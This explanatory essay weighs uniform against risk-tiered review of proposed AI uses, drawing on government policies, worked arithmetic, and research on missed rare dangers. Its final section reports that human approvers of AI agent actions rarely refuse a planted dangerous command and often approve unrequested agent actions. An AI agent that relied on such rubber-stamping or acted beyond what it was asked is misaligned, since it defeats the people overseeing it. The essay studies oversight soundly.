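# What It Costs to Review Low-Risk and High-Risk AI Uses in One Process

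## What does it mean for low-risk and high-risk AI uses to share one review?

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) require each proposed AI use, model or project to pass a review before it may go ahead. The reviewers may be lawyers, security staff, data specialists or a committee of senior managers, and they can approve a proposal, send it back for changes or refuse it. Some proposals could do far more harm than others, but a tool that tidies up prose and a system that helps decide who gets welfare payments often go through the same process, or at least start in the same queue. That arrangement has drawbacks, and so does the usual remedy of sorting the cases first.

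The problem arises in three settings. An organisation adopting AI tools has to decide which staff requests deserve a close look. A government regulating AI has to decide which uses carry extra duties. The US government does this with its "high-impact" label, which the National Law Review describes as covering AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. A developer has to decide whether to release a model, often under a safety framework (its published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies partly on whether they have set out how they make this decision.

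A government department might have to clear two AI systems before using them. One drafts the internal staff newsletter from teams' notes. The other reads and scores claims for a welfare benefit, and caseworkers use the scores when deciding whether to pay, refuse or investigate. An error in the newsletter might be a garbled job title, which an editor would fix, but errors in the scoring could leave people who qualify for support without it, possibly a great many of them before anyone notices the pattern.

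### The steps of a review

A typical review consists of intake, triage, examination, decision and follow-up. Australia's federal rules for government AI are a convenient guide because they cover all five stages.

At intake, the team that wants a system describes it to whoever runs the review. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*, part of the Australian government's policy on its own use of AI, requires agencies to check during the design phase whether the policy covers each new AI use. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) lists the criteria. For example, the policy covers a use that could do more than insignificant harm, materially influences administrative decisions, or draws on personal information by design. The benefit system meets all three of these criteria. The newsletter tool probably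 meets none of them, but the policy would apply if someone built it to pull birthdays and promotions from the staff directory, because it would then handle personal information.

Reviewers can only examine AI uses that somebody tells them about. The Audit Office of NSW's *Internal controls and governance 2026* (2026) covers AI in ten agencies of the Australian state of New South Wales (NSW). All ten kept a register of AI uses, but four of the registers included only uses that agencies had assessed under the state's AI framework. A system that nobody submitted for assessment would also be missing from those four registers.

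Triage assigns each case a risk level before anyone reviews it in depth. In the federal procedure, an assessing officer goes through a list of risk categories, judges how likely and how bad each harm would be, and reads a rating off a matrix. The highest rating in any category becomes the rating for the whole case. Where officers disagree or are unsure, the Digital Transformation Agency tells them to choose the higher rating, and it warns that underestimating risks could lead to inadequate risk management later. The assessing officer may come from the business area that wants the system, so the process relies heavily on a second person, the approving officer, who must confirm that the analysis supports the result.

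The benefit system should rate as high-risk on any sensible scale. The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk. The European Commission reads that entry as excluding a tool that only indicates which office or caseworker should assess an application. Two systems in the same benefits office, working on the same claims, can therefore fall into different categories, so whoever sorts them has to understand what each one does.

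Examination is the slow part of the review. The full Australian assessment covers fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, transparency, contestability (whether people can challenge a decision), human-centred values and accountability. For the benefit system, these headings raise hard questions, such as whether the training data came from past decisions that were themselves biased, whether error rates differ between groups of claimants, whether the team set measurable acceptance criteria and the system met them in testing, and whether a refused claimant can find out why. The agency also generally needs express legislative authority to automate an administrative decision under an Act. Most of these questions have no sensible answer for the newsletter team, but someone still has to write "not applicable" in each box and someone else has to read it.

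Then a person or body with authority decides. In Australia, if any risk is rated medium or above, the team must complete the full assessment, cut back the system until every risk is low, or abandon it. For uses rated high, the agency must also put a designated board or a senior executive in charge of governance. OPM, the US federal government's personnel office, has an AI governance board chaired by the agency's director. It meets at least quarterly to review impact assessments, approve movement between development phases and consider waiver requests. If a newsletter tool had to go before a board that met four times a year, it could wait three months for a slot and then take up time needed to review the benefit system.

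Approved systems need follow-up because they can change. The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to monitor uses the policy covers, update the assessment when a use's scope or operation materially changes, and review high-risk uses at least every 12 months. It also tells them to watch for changes they did not make, such as a vendor's update. Even a use outside the policy needs a new check if it changes materially. If the newsletter tool started answering staff questions about pay and leave, for example, it would need a new check because its low rating was based on its earlier use.

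### Uniform and tiered review

A uniform review applies the same requirements to every case, whatever its risk. In a tiered review, the depth depends on the risk level assigned to the case. The least demanding route is called the light track, and the most demanding is called the full review.

New South Wales has replaced a single AI assessment with a tiered one. In an interview published by the NSW Government, Daniel Ward of the state's Office for AI describes the old assessment as "one-size-fits-all". It took more than 40 hours and needed a lot of expert input, which Ward calls a barrier for low-risk uses. The new version starts with 16 questions about matters such as how autonomous the system is, what data it uses and what decisions it influences. Ward says this stage takes 15 minutes. Agencies use a deeper set of tools only if the answers indicate higher risk. They used to rate their own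 risk, but a built-in scoring rule now calculates the level from their answers.

On those figures, a newsletter tool that stops at the first stage takes about 1/160 of the time it once did. The office that designed the new form made these estimates. The NSW Government's *NSW strengthens AI oversight with modernised framework* gives a looser estimate of under 30 minutes, but the saving is large either way. The benefit system would not get this saving. The state's own example of a high-risk use is a public chatbot that helps people apply for government services, which is milder than benefit scoring. Even so, the chatbot needs a privacy impact assessment and cyber security and legal review, and it goes to a central AI Review Committee.

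Even so, the two systems share a process. Both teams answer the same 16 questions, and the same scoring rule sorts their systems. With tiering, this shared part of the review is smaller and comes first. A later state policy makes the shared first step explicit. According to techpartner.news' *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy*, agencies must register all AI uses on one platform, and registration determines whether a use needs an assessment at all.

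The drawback of the new form is that the next step depends heavily on 15 minutes of answers from the agency that wants the system. Under the old form, a team that played down its benefit system still had to go through the same 40 hours as everyone else, and an expert might have noticed the problem. A scoring rule removes some of the subjectivity of self-rating, but it cannot correct for a team that misunderstands its own system or describes benefit scoring as help with paperwork.

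### The four outcomes of triage

People sort the cases before anyone knows for certain how dangerous they are. Each case is either low-risk or high-risk and can take one of two routes, so there are four possible results.

| | Goes to full review | Goes to the light track |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous case** (benefit scoring) | Danger caught: experts examine the system before it touches a claim | Danger missed: the system goes live after a short form |
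| **Harmless case** (newsletter tool) | Harmless case burdened: weeks of work to clear a drafting aid | Harmless case cleared: the team starts the same day |

The missed danger is under-scrutiny, where a dangerous case gets less review than its risk warrants, and the burdened newsletter is over-scrutiny, where a harmless case gets more. A "caught" case has only reached the people who are supposed to examine it, and they may still approve it.

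A uniform review applies the same standard to every use. A demanding standard gives the newsletter team unnecessary work, while an easy one leaves benefit claimants with too little protection. A tiered review can give both cases the right level of scrutiny, but it can also misclassify both. Officials can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. The Australian rule about choosing the higher rating, for instance, will send some harmless tools to full review so that fewer dangerous ones avoid it. Whether that is worthwhile depends partly on how rare dangerous cases are and how many hours the reviewers have.

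Too much review is also easier to notice than too little. A team stuck in a pointless review knows it and complains, but when a dangerous system gets through on a short form, everyone involved is happy with the speed, at least until something goes wrong.

### The case against treating every use alike

*AI Risk Management Needs a Better Model* (Mills, Bickford and colleagues, 2026), an article from the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG), bluntly criticises uniform review. It argues that companies built their review processes for a handful of centrally managed models and now have hundreds of systems and tools to deal with. When every use gets the same treatment, it says, low-risk requests "rob high-risk initiatives of the deep attention they deserve." Several departments review the same submission and often reach different conclusions. Frustrated teams drop good ideas or go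 around the process, which produces "shadow AI", or AI used without the organisation's approval.

Their remedy is a short questionnaire that routes each request into one of four lanes. Common, low-risk uses go to "self-service", which they think could handle at least 75% of requests within hours. Uses with elevated but familiar risks get a quick check that takes days, and may make up as much as 20%. High or novel risks, perhaps 5% to 15% of applications, go to a team of specialists. The last lane is for uses the organisation prohibits. The newsletter tool would clearly be self-service, like the article's example of an assistant that summarises meetings and drafts follow-up emails. Benefit scoring would go to the specialists, alongside an assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans.

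Teams in the self-service lane don't wait for approval. They answer the triage questionnaire, follow standard practice and go ahead, while the organisation keeps a record of the project. The questionnaire is then the only check before launch, so if the 75% estimate is right, most requests will depend on it alone for protection.

The argument involves three separate costs, and each could be real without the others:

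- **Rubber-stamping** is approving a case without an examination that could have led to refusal. A reviewer who has signed off forty drafting tools this month may sign off the benefit system in the same way.
- **Avoidance** is keeping a case out of review by not submitting it, relabelling it, splitting it or using an unapproved tool. A team that really narrows its system to lower the risk is doing what the Australian rules allow. A team that narrows only the description is avoiding review.
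- **Under-scrutiny** can happen under either design. In a uniform review, harmless cases may crowd out dangerous ones. In a tiered review, the sorting may send a dangerous case down the light track. BCG's remedy is aimed at the crowding, and it makes the organisation more dependent on the sorting.

Mills and colleagues offer no data for any of this. They don't count dangerous systems that slipped through a crowded review or compare companies before and after a change of process, and their percentages are guesses about what a tiered system might look like. BCG also sells the remedy. Its page *What is Responsible AI?* lists Mills and Bickford among its consulting experts and describes work for a US financial services firm that included "an AI risk assessment and tiering methodology". The claim isn't false just because BCG has a commercial interest in it, but that interest is a reason to want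 evidence from elsewhere.

*Building Trust in Government AI*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, makes a similar complaint. It reports that under New South Wales's old assessment framework, agencies often brought in experts too early or too frequently, which stretched limited capacity and diverted effort from high-value assessments. CSIRO has no consultancy contract to win, but it helped the state redesign the assessment and so has some interest in finding fault with the original. The report gives no figures for the diverted effort.

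Both accounts also leave out what the department would do with the time it saves. Forty hours saved on reviewing a newsletter tool help benefit claimants only if a reviewer spends them on the benefit system. The department could instead use them to shorten the queue or employ fewer reviewers.

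## How much danger is missed when scrutiny is spread evenly?

A made-up example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, can show what those saved hours would be worth if reviewers spent them on dangerous cases. An organisation receives 200 proposals, and its reviewers have 400 hours. Ten of the proposals are dangerous, but nobody knows beforehand which ten.

Suppose a reviewer who spends h hours on a dangerous case has a 1 − exp(−h/8) chance of spotting the danger, where exp is the exponential function. Each hour then brings roughly a 12% chance of spotting a danger that the earlier hours missed. Eight hours give a 63% chance and sixteen give 86%, so the second eight add much less than the first. The formula comes from search theory, which began with US Navy analysts hunting submarines in the Second World War (Hong, 2026, *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*).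 It assumes that reviewers stay equally alert however many harmless cases they have just read, which may overestimate how many dangers they spot.

### Two hours each, or twelve hours for some

A uniform review gives every proposal two hours. Reviewers then have a 22% chance of spotting each danger, so they can expect to catch about 2.2 of the 10.

In the tiered version, triage flags 70% of the dangerous proposals and 10% of the harmless ones, so 7 dangerous and 19 harmless proposals go to full review. The other 174 get half an hour each on the light track, which uses 87 hours and leaves about 12 hours for each flagged proposal.

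| Route | Cases | Dangerous cases | Hours per case | Chance of spotting a danger | Dangers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform review | 200 | 10 | 2 | 22% | 2.2 |
| Tiered: full review | 26 | 7 | 12 | 78% | 5.4 |
| Tiered: light track | 174 | 3 | 0.5 | 6% | 0.2 |

With the same staff, tiered review catches about 5.6 dangerous cases, two and a half times as many as uniform review. Uniform review would need about 1,320 hours to catch as many. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of tiering because it assumes triage takes no time. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes sorting each proposal, tiered review would catch about 5.2 cases.

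### When tiering does worse

If triage wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases, tiering catches more dangerous cases than uniform review once triage flags about one dangerous case in five. That is a low bar, but picking a tenth of all proposals at random would not meet it. Reviewers would then catch only 1.4 dangerous cases, fewer than under uniform review, because they would spend more than 15 hours on each of 20 arbitrary proposals and very little time on the rest.

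Counting cases also treats every danger as equally bad. Three dangerous proposals end up on the light track, where the chance of spotting each is 6%, compared with 22% under uniform review. Suppose those three are the worst of the ten, and each would do k times as much harm as any of the others. If an ordinary dangerous case does one unit of harm, uniform review prevents 0.22 × (7 + 3k) units and tiered review prevents 5.4 + 0.06 × 3k units. The two are equal when k is about eight. When k is higher, uniform review prevents more harm, even though it catches fewer than half as many cases.

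A factor of eight is realistic. The number of people affected can produce it alone, as when a benefit-scoring system covers 80,000 claimants instead of 10,000. Determining whether real triage errors fall on the worst cases requires evidence as well as arithmetic.

### Where the next hour should go

Both results follow from a general rule that the last hour spent on each case should prevent the same amount of expected harm. If an hour on the benefit system would prevent more than an hour on the newsletter tool, a manager can reduce the total harm by moving an hour from the tool to the system, and should keep moving hours until an hour on either would prevent the same amount. Some cases may deserve no time, because even their first hour would prevent less harm than an hour elsewhere. Hong's earlier *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) describes the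 same procedure for searches, in which effort goes wherever the rate of return is currently highest.

In the example, one more hour on a case is worth roughly

chance that the case is dangerous × harm if it is × (1/8) × exp(−h/8).

A flagged case has a 27% chance of being dangerous (7 in 26), and a light-track case has a 1.7% chance (3 in 174). If all dangers are equally harmful, the last minute of a full review is worth 3.7 times as much as the last minute of a light-track check. Following the rule would then mean dropping the half-hour check and spending all 400 hours on the flagged cases, which would catch about 6.0 dangerous cases. The half-hour check is justified only if the dangers that triage misses are at least 3.7 times as harmful as the ones it finds.

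If they are eight times worse, the rule gives about 1.3 hours to each light-track case and 6.7 to each flagged one, which prevents about 10% more harm than uniform review. So a manager who knew that triage was missing the worst cases would do better to lengthen the light track than to scrap the tiers. But this is hard to know. Hong (2026) shows that a search plan can be the best possible given the searcher's beliefs and still actually do worse than another plan. In one example, the searcher thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the target is in the first of two places, and it is there. A plan that searches that place more heavily looks worse given the searcher's beliefs, but it cuts the real chance of missing the target by 29%.

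Hong also proves that this gap closes if the search goes on long enough, provided the searcher never ruled out the true location. Reviewers with 400 hours for 200 proposals have far too little time for that. The condition still matters to them, because a light track with no examination treats every case on it as certainly safe. That is a decent reason to keep the half hour even where the arithmetic favors dropping it.

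The rule does not always put the scariest case first. *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (Cary Coglianese, The Regulatory Review, 2019) compares four hypothetical options for a regulator. One addresses the largest possible loss, but costs $55 for a benefit of $10. Another addresses the largest risk, meaning the loss multiplied by its probability, and yields a net benefit of $5. The best option addresses a slightly smaller risk, costs only $10, and yields a net benefit of $18. By the same reasoning, a frightening proposal justifies another hour of a review office's time only if the reviewer has a fair chance of finding something in it.

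The rule also does not determine how bad each harm is, so somebody has to decide how a wrongly refused benefit compares with a leaked home address. Baldwin and Black (2016) call such choices "inescapably normative and political" in *Driving Priorities in Risk-based Regulation*.

Reviewers who can keep a list of the cases they have cleared do best to work through the cases once, from the riskiest to the least risky, and a review office with a proper register can do this. The mathematical objection to concentrating on high-risk cases applies to screeners who don't remember whom they have cleared. William Press's *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* finds that in airport-style screening of this kind, checking people in proportion to their prior risk works no better than checking them at random, because the screeners keep stopping the same innocent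 people who look risky. Press's best strategy for these screeners is to check people in proportion to the square root of their risk, which spreads the checks more widely.

### What the queue adds

The example so far leaves out time. In practice, proposals arrive week by week, and harmless ones delay every proposal behind them even if reviewers eventually approve all the harmless ones.

Take the simplest textbook queue, with a single review desk, proposals that arrive at random and reviews that vary in length. If the desk can finish c reviews a week and a proposals arrive, the average wait before a review starts is a / (c × (c − a)) weeks. With a capacity of 10 reviews a week:

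- 9 arrivals a week mean an average wait of 0.9 weeks.
- 9.8 arrivals a week mean an average wait of 4.9 weeks.

Arrivals rise by less than a tenth, but the wait grows more than fivefold because the desk's spare capacity, which it needs to clear the backlog after a busy spell, drops from one review a week to a fifth of one. An office with 9.8 arrivals a week could cut the average wait to about 0.75 weeks by moving a tenth of them to a self-service lane. That is the best case, because the proposals it moved would probably be the quick ones, and removing them would free less than a tenth of the reviewers' time.

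The harm from waiting for review depends on the proposal. If the tool is useful and harmless, people go without it for weeks. A dangerous system that hasn't launched hurts nobody during the wait, but one that is already running and needs a new review after a vendor update keeps making decisions in the meantime.

### Flagging everything

Officers who sort cases will be tempted to send almost all of them to full review if they are blamed for every dangerous case on the light track but never for a harmless one in full review.

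The economist Előd Takáts analysed this incentive in banking in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). Banks watch their customers' transfers and report suspicious ones to the government, which uses the reports to choose what to investigate. In Takáts's model, a bank that pays to monitor a transfer gets an imperfect signal of whether it is money laundering. The bank can then report the transfer, but it can't convey how suspicious the transfer was. The bank pays a fine if investigators later prove laundering in a transfer it didn't report, while reporting an innocent customer costs it only the paperwork.

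In the model, the bank doesn't monitor transfers when fines are low. Moderate fines make it monitor and report only the suspicious transfers. When fines are very high, it reports everything to be safe, and the reports stop carrying information. Suppose one transfer in a hundred is laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. A report raises the probability of laundering from 1% to about 8% if the bank reports only suspicious transfers, but leaves it at 1% if the bank reports every transfer. When the bank reports everything, investigators in the model prosecute laundering no more often than if it had reported nothing, and society still pays for the monitoring and paperwork.

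The same thing happens in the worked example. Suppose nervous officers flag 90% of dangerous cases and half of the harmless ones. One dangerous case goes to the light track instead of three, but 104 proposals are now in full review with about 3.4 hours each, and the reviewers catch 3.2 dangerous cases, down from 5.6. If the officers flagged everything, review would be uniform again and the reviewers would catch 2.2. The Australian instruction to choose the higher rating when in doubt is sensible for any one case, but if officers are often in doubt, it could reduce the number of dangerous cases caught.

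Takáts proposes lower fines, plus a fee for each report so that banks bear some of the cost of needless ones. A review office could do something similar by counting both false alarms and misses against its officers. Unlike the banks in the model, the office can also use a triage form to record why an officer flagged a case and how sure the officer was.

The evidence that banks behave this way is mixed. Takáts notes that US fines and reports both rose over roughly a decade while prosecutions for money laundering fell, even though estimates of the amount laundered were stable. That fits the model, but a change in prosecutors' priorities could also explain it. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) uses much better data, covering inspections of Italian banks and the quality of the reports they filed before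 and after. Inspections led banks to file more reports, and the increase was not confined to low-quality ones. Pressure from an authority can evidently make people more vigilant as well as more defensive. But an inspection is milder than a $50 million fine, so the Italian result doesn't show that heavy penalties are safe.

### Strict rules and few of them

Heavy scrutiny can also reduce how many things get scrutinized. John Mendeloff's *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?* (1981) made this argument about toxic chemicals in American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets the exposure limits, typically sought the strictest limit that would survive in court. Each rule therefore needed extensive evidence, drew lawsuits from industry and tied up staff for years. Meanwhile, the government's research institute had recommended more than thirty new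 or tighter limits that OSHA had not addressed.

Mendeloff compares one new standard a year that cuts exposure by 95% with five that each cut it by 50%. If the five substances were equally harmful and equally widespread, and harm rose in proportion to exposure, the five looser standards would remove more than two and a half times as much harm. They would probably also be cheaper per life saved, because the last few percentage points of a reduction tend to cost the most. Mendeloff cites estimates that OSHA's arsenic standard cost about $20 million for each cancer death averted, while its asbestos standard cost less than $200,000 and accounted for almost 90% of the cancer deaths averted by the five standards in those estimates.

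In a 1990 article on the paradoxes of the regulatory state, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that overregulation produces underregulation. Officials who are allowed to respond to a hazard only with a drastic rule will often choose not to respond.

An AI office with a 40-hour form is similarly tempted to define "AI" narrowly, so that fewer systems need the form and its workload stays manageable. The worked example would not include the resulting harm, because it starts from a fixed set of 200 proposals.

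Mendeloff calls the empirical case "much weaker" than the conceptual one. The agencies were also young, short of qualified staff and unsure of the science, and any of these could explain a slow pace. Buzbee offers another explanation, the "regulatory commons". When many bodies could act on a problem, each has reason to leave it to the others. If that is why an AI use goes unexamined, a shorter form won't help, and the organisation needs to make somebody responsible for reviewing it.

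### Low-risk cases that don't stay low-risk

Most arguments for tiering concern the dangerous cases. *When risk-based regulation aims low* (Black and Baldwin, 2012), a study for the environmental regulators of the United Kingdom and Ireland, looked at the cases that get less attention. It found that "low risk" in practice means low priority, so the label reflects how much a case matters to the regulator as well as how dangerous it is. Money also affects the label, since divisions may exaggerate their risks to win resources, or a regulator may identify only as many high risks as it has staff to handle.

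Some AI uses are low-risk because they could never do much damage. Others could do a lot, but good management keeps the risk down. A benefit-scoring tool might get a low rating because a caseworker checks every score before acting on it. If the caseworkers get busy and start accepting scores unread, the same software becomes as dangerous as it would be without them.

Small risks can also add up. Black and Baldwin give the example of thousands of farms that each wash a little effluent into the same river. An inspector who rates the farms one at a time will call each of them low-risk, but would see a serious problem by rating the practice of washing out milking parlours as a whole. A review office could face the same difficulty if forty teams each use the same drafting tool for letters to the public.

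Keeping track of all this costs money, although the light track is meant to save it. Precise scoring takes staff time, so regulators have to assess the lowest-risk cases only roughly. Officials in the survey said their agencies were generally good at noticing changes in risk, but many added that it was very hard and often happened only after a complaint. When something goes wrong at a low-priority site, the regulator has to explain in public why it had focused on other sites.

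Even so, Black and Baldwin do not recommend equal attention for every site. They cite evidence that inspections can have little effect on compliance, and that longer gaps between visits make little or no difference to how fast compliance declines. If so, a regulator loses less than it might fear by visiting low-risk sites less often. They took a similar line in an earlier article, *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010), about regulators in many fields, from food safety to finance. They acknowledged that many people thought the British version of risk-based regulation had failed to protect the public from the collapse of the banks in 2007–9, and proposed making the approach more alert to change and to the regulator's own performance.

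### The case for uniform review

Uniform review has advantages. It is easy to explain, and because every team answers the same questions, nobody has to justify why one department waited three months and another started the same day. It also needs no scoring system, which saves time and avoids arguments about risk ratings. The environmental officials in Black and Baldwin's research, for example, could not agree on whether coal-fired power stations counted as low-risk.

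A process without risk labels also gives people no label to game. Takáts describes how American money launderers break large deposits into smaller ones to avoid the rule that banks must report cash transactions over $10,000. Under a risk-based review, a team could similarly split one benefits system into several components that sound harmless. Under a uniform review, each component would get the same two hours, so splitting the system would only add paperwork, though the team could still try to avoid review altogether.

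Equal scrutiny can spread a burden unfairly, which weakens the argument for equal treatment. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* discusses police officers who paid so little attention to risk when frisking people for weapons that they frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. They could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks, especially of minorities, by frisking only the people likely to be armed.

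The best argument for uniform review is that it makes no triage errors, and this argument is stronger when reviewers have more time. If the light track stays at half an hour per proposal, tiered review can't catch more than 7.2 of the 10 dangerous cases, however many hours are added elsewhere, because three of them are in the light track. Uniform review catches more than that once it reaches about 10 hours per proposal, or roughly 2,000 hours in all. An organisation with few proposals and plenty of reviewers might reasonably skip the sorting.

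Uniform review also does well against dangers that are quick to find. If the 8 in the formula were a 1, so that a single hour gave a 63% chance of spotting a danger, spending two hours on each proposal would catch 8.6 of the 10 dangers and tiered review would catch 8.2. Some questions can be answered that quickly, such as whether an AI use sends personal data to an outside company, and it makes sense to ask them of every proposal. Finding out whether a scoring system makes more mistakes about some groups of claimants than others takes days of testing, and an office with 400 hours can't do that for all 200 proposals.

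## Do reviewers stop looking when most of what they see is harmless?

The worked example assumed that reviewers stay equally alert however many harmless cases they have just read. People who complain about rubber-stamping think reviewers become less alert. Much of the evidence comes from others who look for rare dangers among harmless cases, such as radiologists, airport screeners and research ethics boards. In 2026 researchers also published tests of people who approve the actions of AI agents, a task more like reviewing AI uses.

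### Rare targets

In 2005 the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner tested volunteers on a simulated airport baggage screening task. The volunteers missed about 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Psychologists use the term "low-prevalence effect" for this tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes the effect as very robust.

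Part of the reason is that people look less. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on X-ray screening, reports that as targets get rarer, searchers look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there. They also raise fewer false alarms, which suggests they want stronger evidence before calling something a threat.

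Volunteers in a laboratory have little at stake, so *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested radiologists at work. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them from women with confirmed cancers, into the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing a planted case. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory, where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed at the hospital, so those seven were visible enough to someone who expected to find cancer.

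The two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them, though Evans and colleagues reasonably argue that this should have made them less careful. They also read all 100 mammograms in about three hours. If tiredness from volume were the main cause of misses, they should have missed more cancers in that session than they did.

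*When experience does not promote expertise* (Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson, 2021) reports that security professionals also miss fake IDs when these are rare, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports similar failures among airport officers and drivers. But *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the lesions were fairly easy to see.

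Rarity also seems to matter separately for each kind of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a phone game in which players search for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who see a privacy problem every week may likewise stay good at spotting them and still miss a danger that comes up once in two years.

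The radiologists found 88% of the cancers when cancer was common and 70% when it was rare, a loss of about a fifth. If reviewers of AI proposals lost the same share, uniform review in the worked example would catch about 1.8 dangerous cases instead of 2.2, a modest difference. Spreading the hours thinly did much more damage, since tiered review caught 5.6. Tiering would also change how alert reviewers are, because dangerous proposals make up 27% of those in full review but only 1.7% of those in the light track, where reviewers would presumably become less watchful.

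Reviewing an AI proposal differs from reading an X-ray. A reviewer can read the proposal for hours and question the team behind it, so the loss could be smaller, or just different.

### Computer warnings in medicine

Medical software interrupts clinicians with alerts, such as a warning that two drugs interact or a reminder that a patient is due for a vaccine. Clinicians can override an alert by dismissing it and carrying on, much as a reviewer might approve a case that triage has flagged. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research showing that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts.

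The usual explanation is "alert fatigue", which can mean two things. One is overload, where a clinician gets too much information at once to pick out what matters. The other is desensitisation, where a warning loses its effect because the clinician has seen it so often. Ancker and colleagues looked for both in three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at a network of New York health centres, covering almost 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts.

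Clinicians showed signs of overload. Their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% for each additional reminder they received per patient visit, so two more would roughly halve it. Acceptance also fell by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated one about the same patient from the same year. For a typical clinician, that share was more than a quarter. But clinicians who saw more patients were no less responsive than their colleagues, and six newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time.

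So dismissals were associated with the number of interruptions per patient and how repetitive they were, while the amount of work made no visible difference. The equivalent in an AI review office might be three departments each asking the same team the same question about personal data. Reviewers may handle many proposals well and still stop reading forms that repeat what they already know.

The evidence has limits. The researchers didn't assign reminders to clinicians at random, and the same article cites a systematic review that found no relationship between the volume of alerts and the share overridden. The drug alerts were almost useless for testing fatigue, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and that rate could hardly fall further. The researchers also didn't check which dismissals were mistakes. They note that overrides are frequently justified, in which case a high override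 rate partly reflects problems with the software. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a qualitative study from 2026, one participant felt no fatigue from the hospital's alerts because they were so poor that staff didn't rely on them.

### A medical device that did not exist

Ethics boards are more like an AI review office, since they read written proposals and can ask for more information. In the United States, trials of experimental drugs and medical devices on people need approval from these boards, which are called institutional review boards. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, describes an undercover test by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device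 matched several official examples of a "significant risk" device. The investigators then asked three real boards to approve a trial of it.

One board asked for little more than a consent form in simpler language, then approved the trial unanimously. According to its minutes, members thought the study was "probably very safe". The investigators had claimed that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device for sale, and the board accepted this as a reason to skip further risk assessment. With a quick search of the agency's public database, the board would have found no such clearance.

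The second board noticed that the proposal mentioned tests on animals and asked for the results. The third asked for a diagram of the surgical incisions and voted to reject the proposal, which one member called the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The investigators lacked the expertise to answer either board and withdrew.

This is a good example of rubber-stamping because the approving board held a full meeting but did not check the claim on which the device's safety depended. The other two boards saw the problem in the same proposal, but none of the three questioned the forged licence.

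The test cannot show how common such approvals are. GAO deliberately picked boards that asked for little initial paperwork. Even if it had picked three at random, one failure in three would be statistically compatible with a failure rate between about 1% and 91%. The test also provides no evidence that reviewing many harmless proposals led to the approval. The board advertised the speed of its reviews, and that alone may explain the approval.

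GAO's investigators also tested the Department of Health and Human Services and met even less resistance. Researchers who want federal money must file a formal assurance that they will follow the ethics rules and must name the board that will review their work. The department approved an assurance from the fictitious company, which gave a mailbox as its address and named a board that GAO had also invented. Three employees handled about 600 registrations and applications a month, or roughly ten each per working day. But officials told Kutz that they did not check whether applicants' information was true, and that further evaluation would not be worthwhile even if they had more staff.

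### People who approve an AI agent's actions

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI developer Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%. But when Claude proposes a plan of work, users reject it 39% of the time.

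Anthropic also ran an experiment on permission requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

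If reviewers of AI proposals became that much less alert, uniform review in the worked example would catch fewer than one in ten dangerous cases.

Those numbers come from a company explaining why it now lets its classifier make most of these decisions, so it had a reason to publish results that make human approval look bad. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, in an environment built for the study, where a wrong approval would hurt nobody they knew. And people who click quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth request, which would exaggerate the decline. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% for a clearly dangerous command is so low that human approval would look unreliable even if these problems had lowered the rate considerably.

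People outside the software industry did better in an easier test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of the unrequested ones and 94% of the rest. Their choices depended heavily on the action. They approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight 88% of the time, but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. Some approvals of unrequested actions weren't errors, because users can welcome help they didn't ask for.

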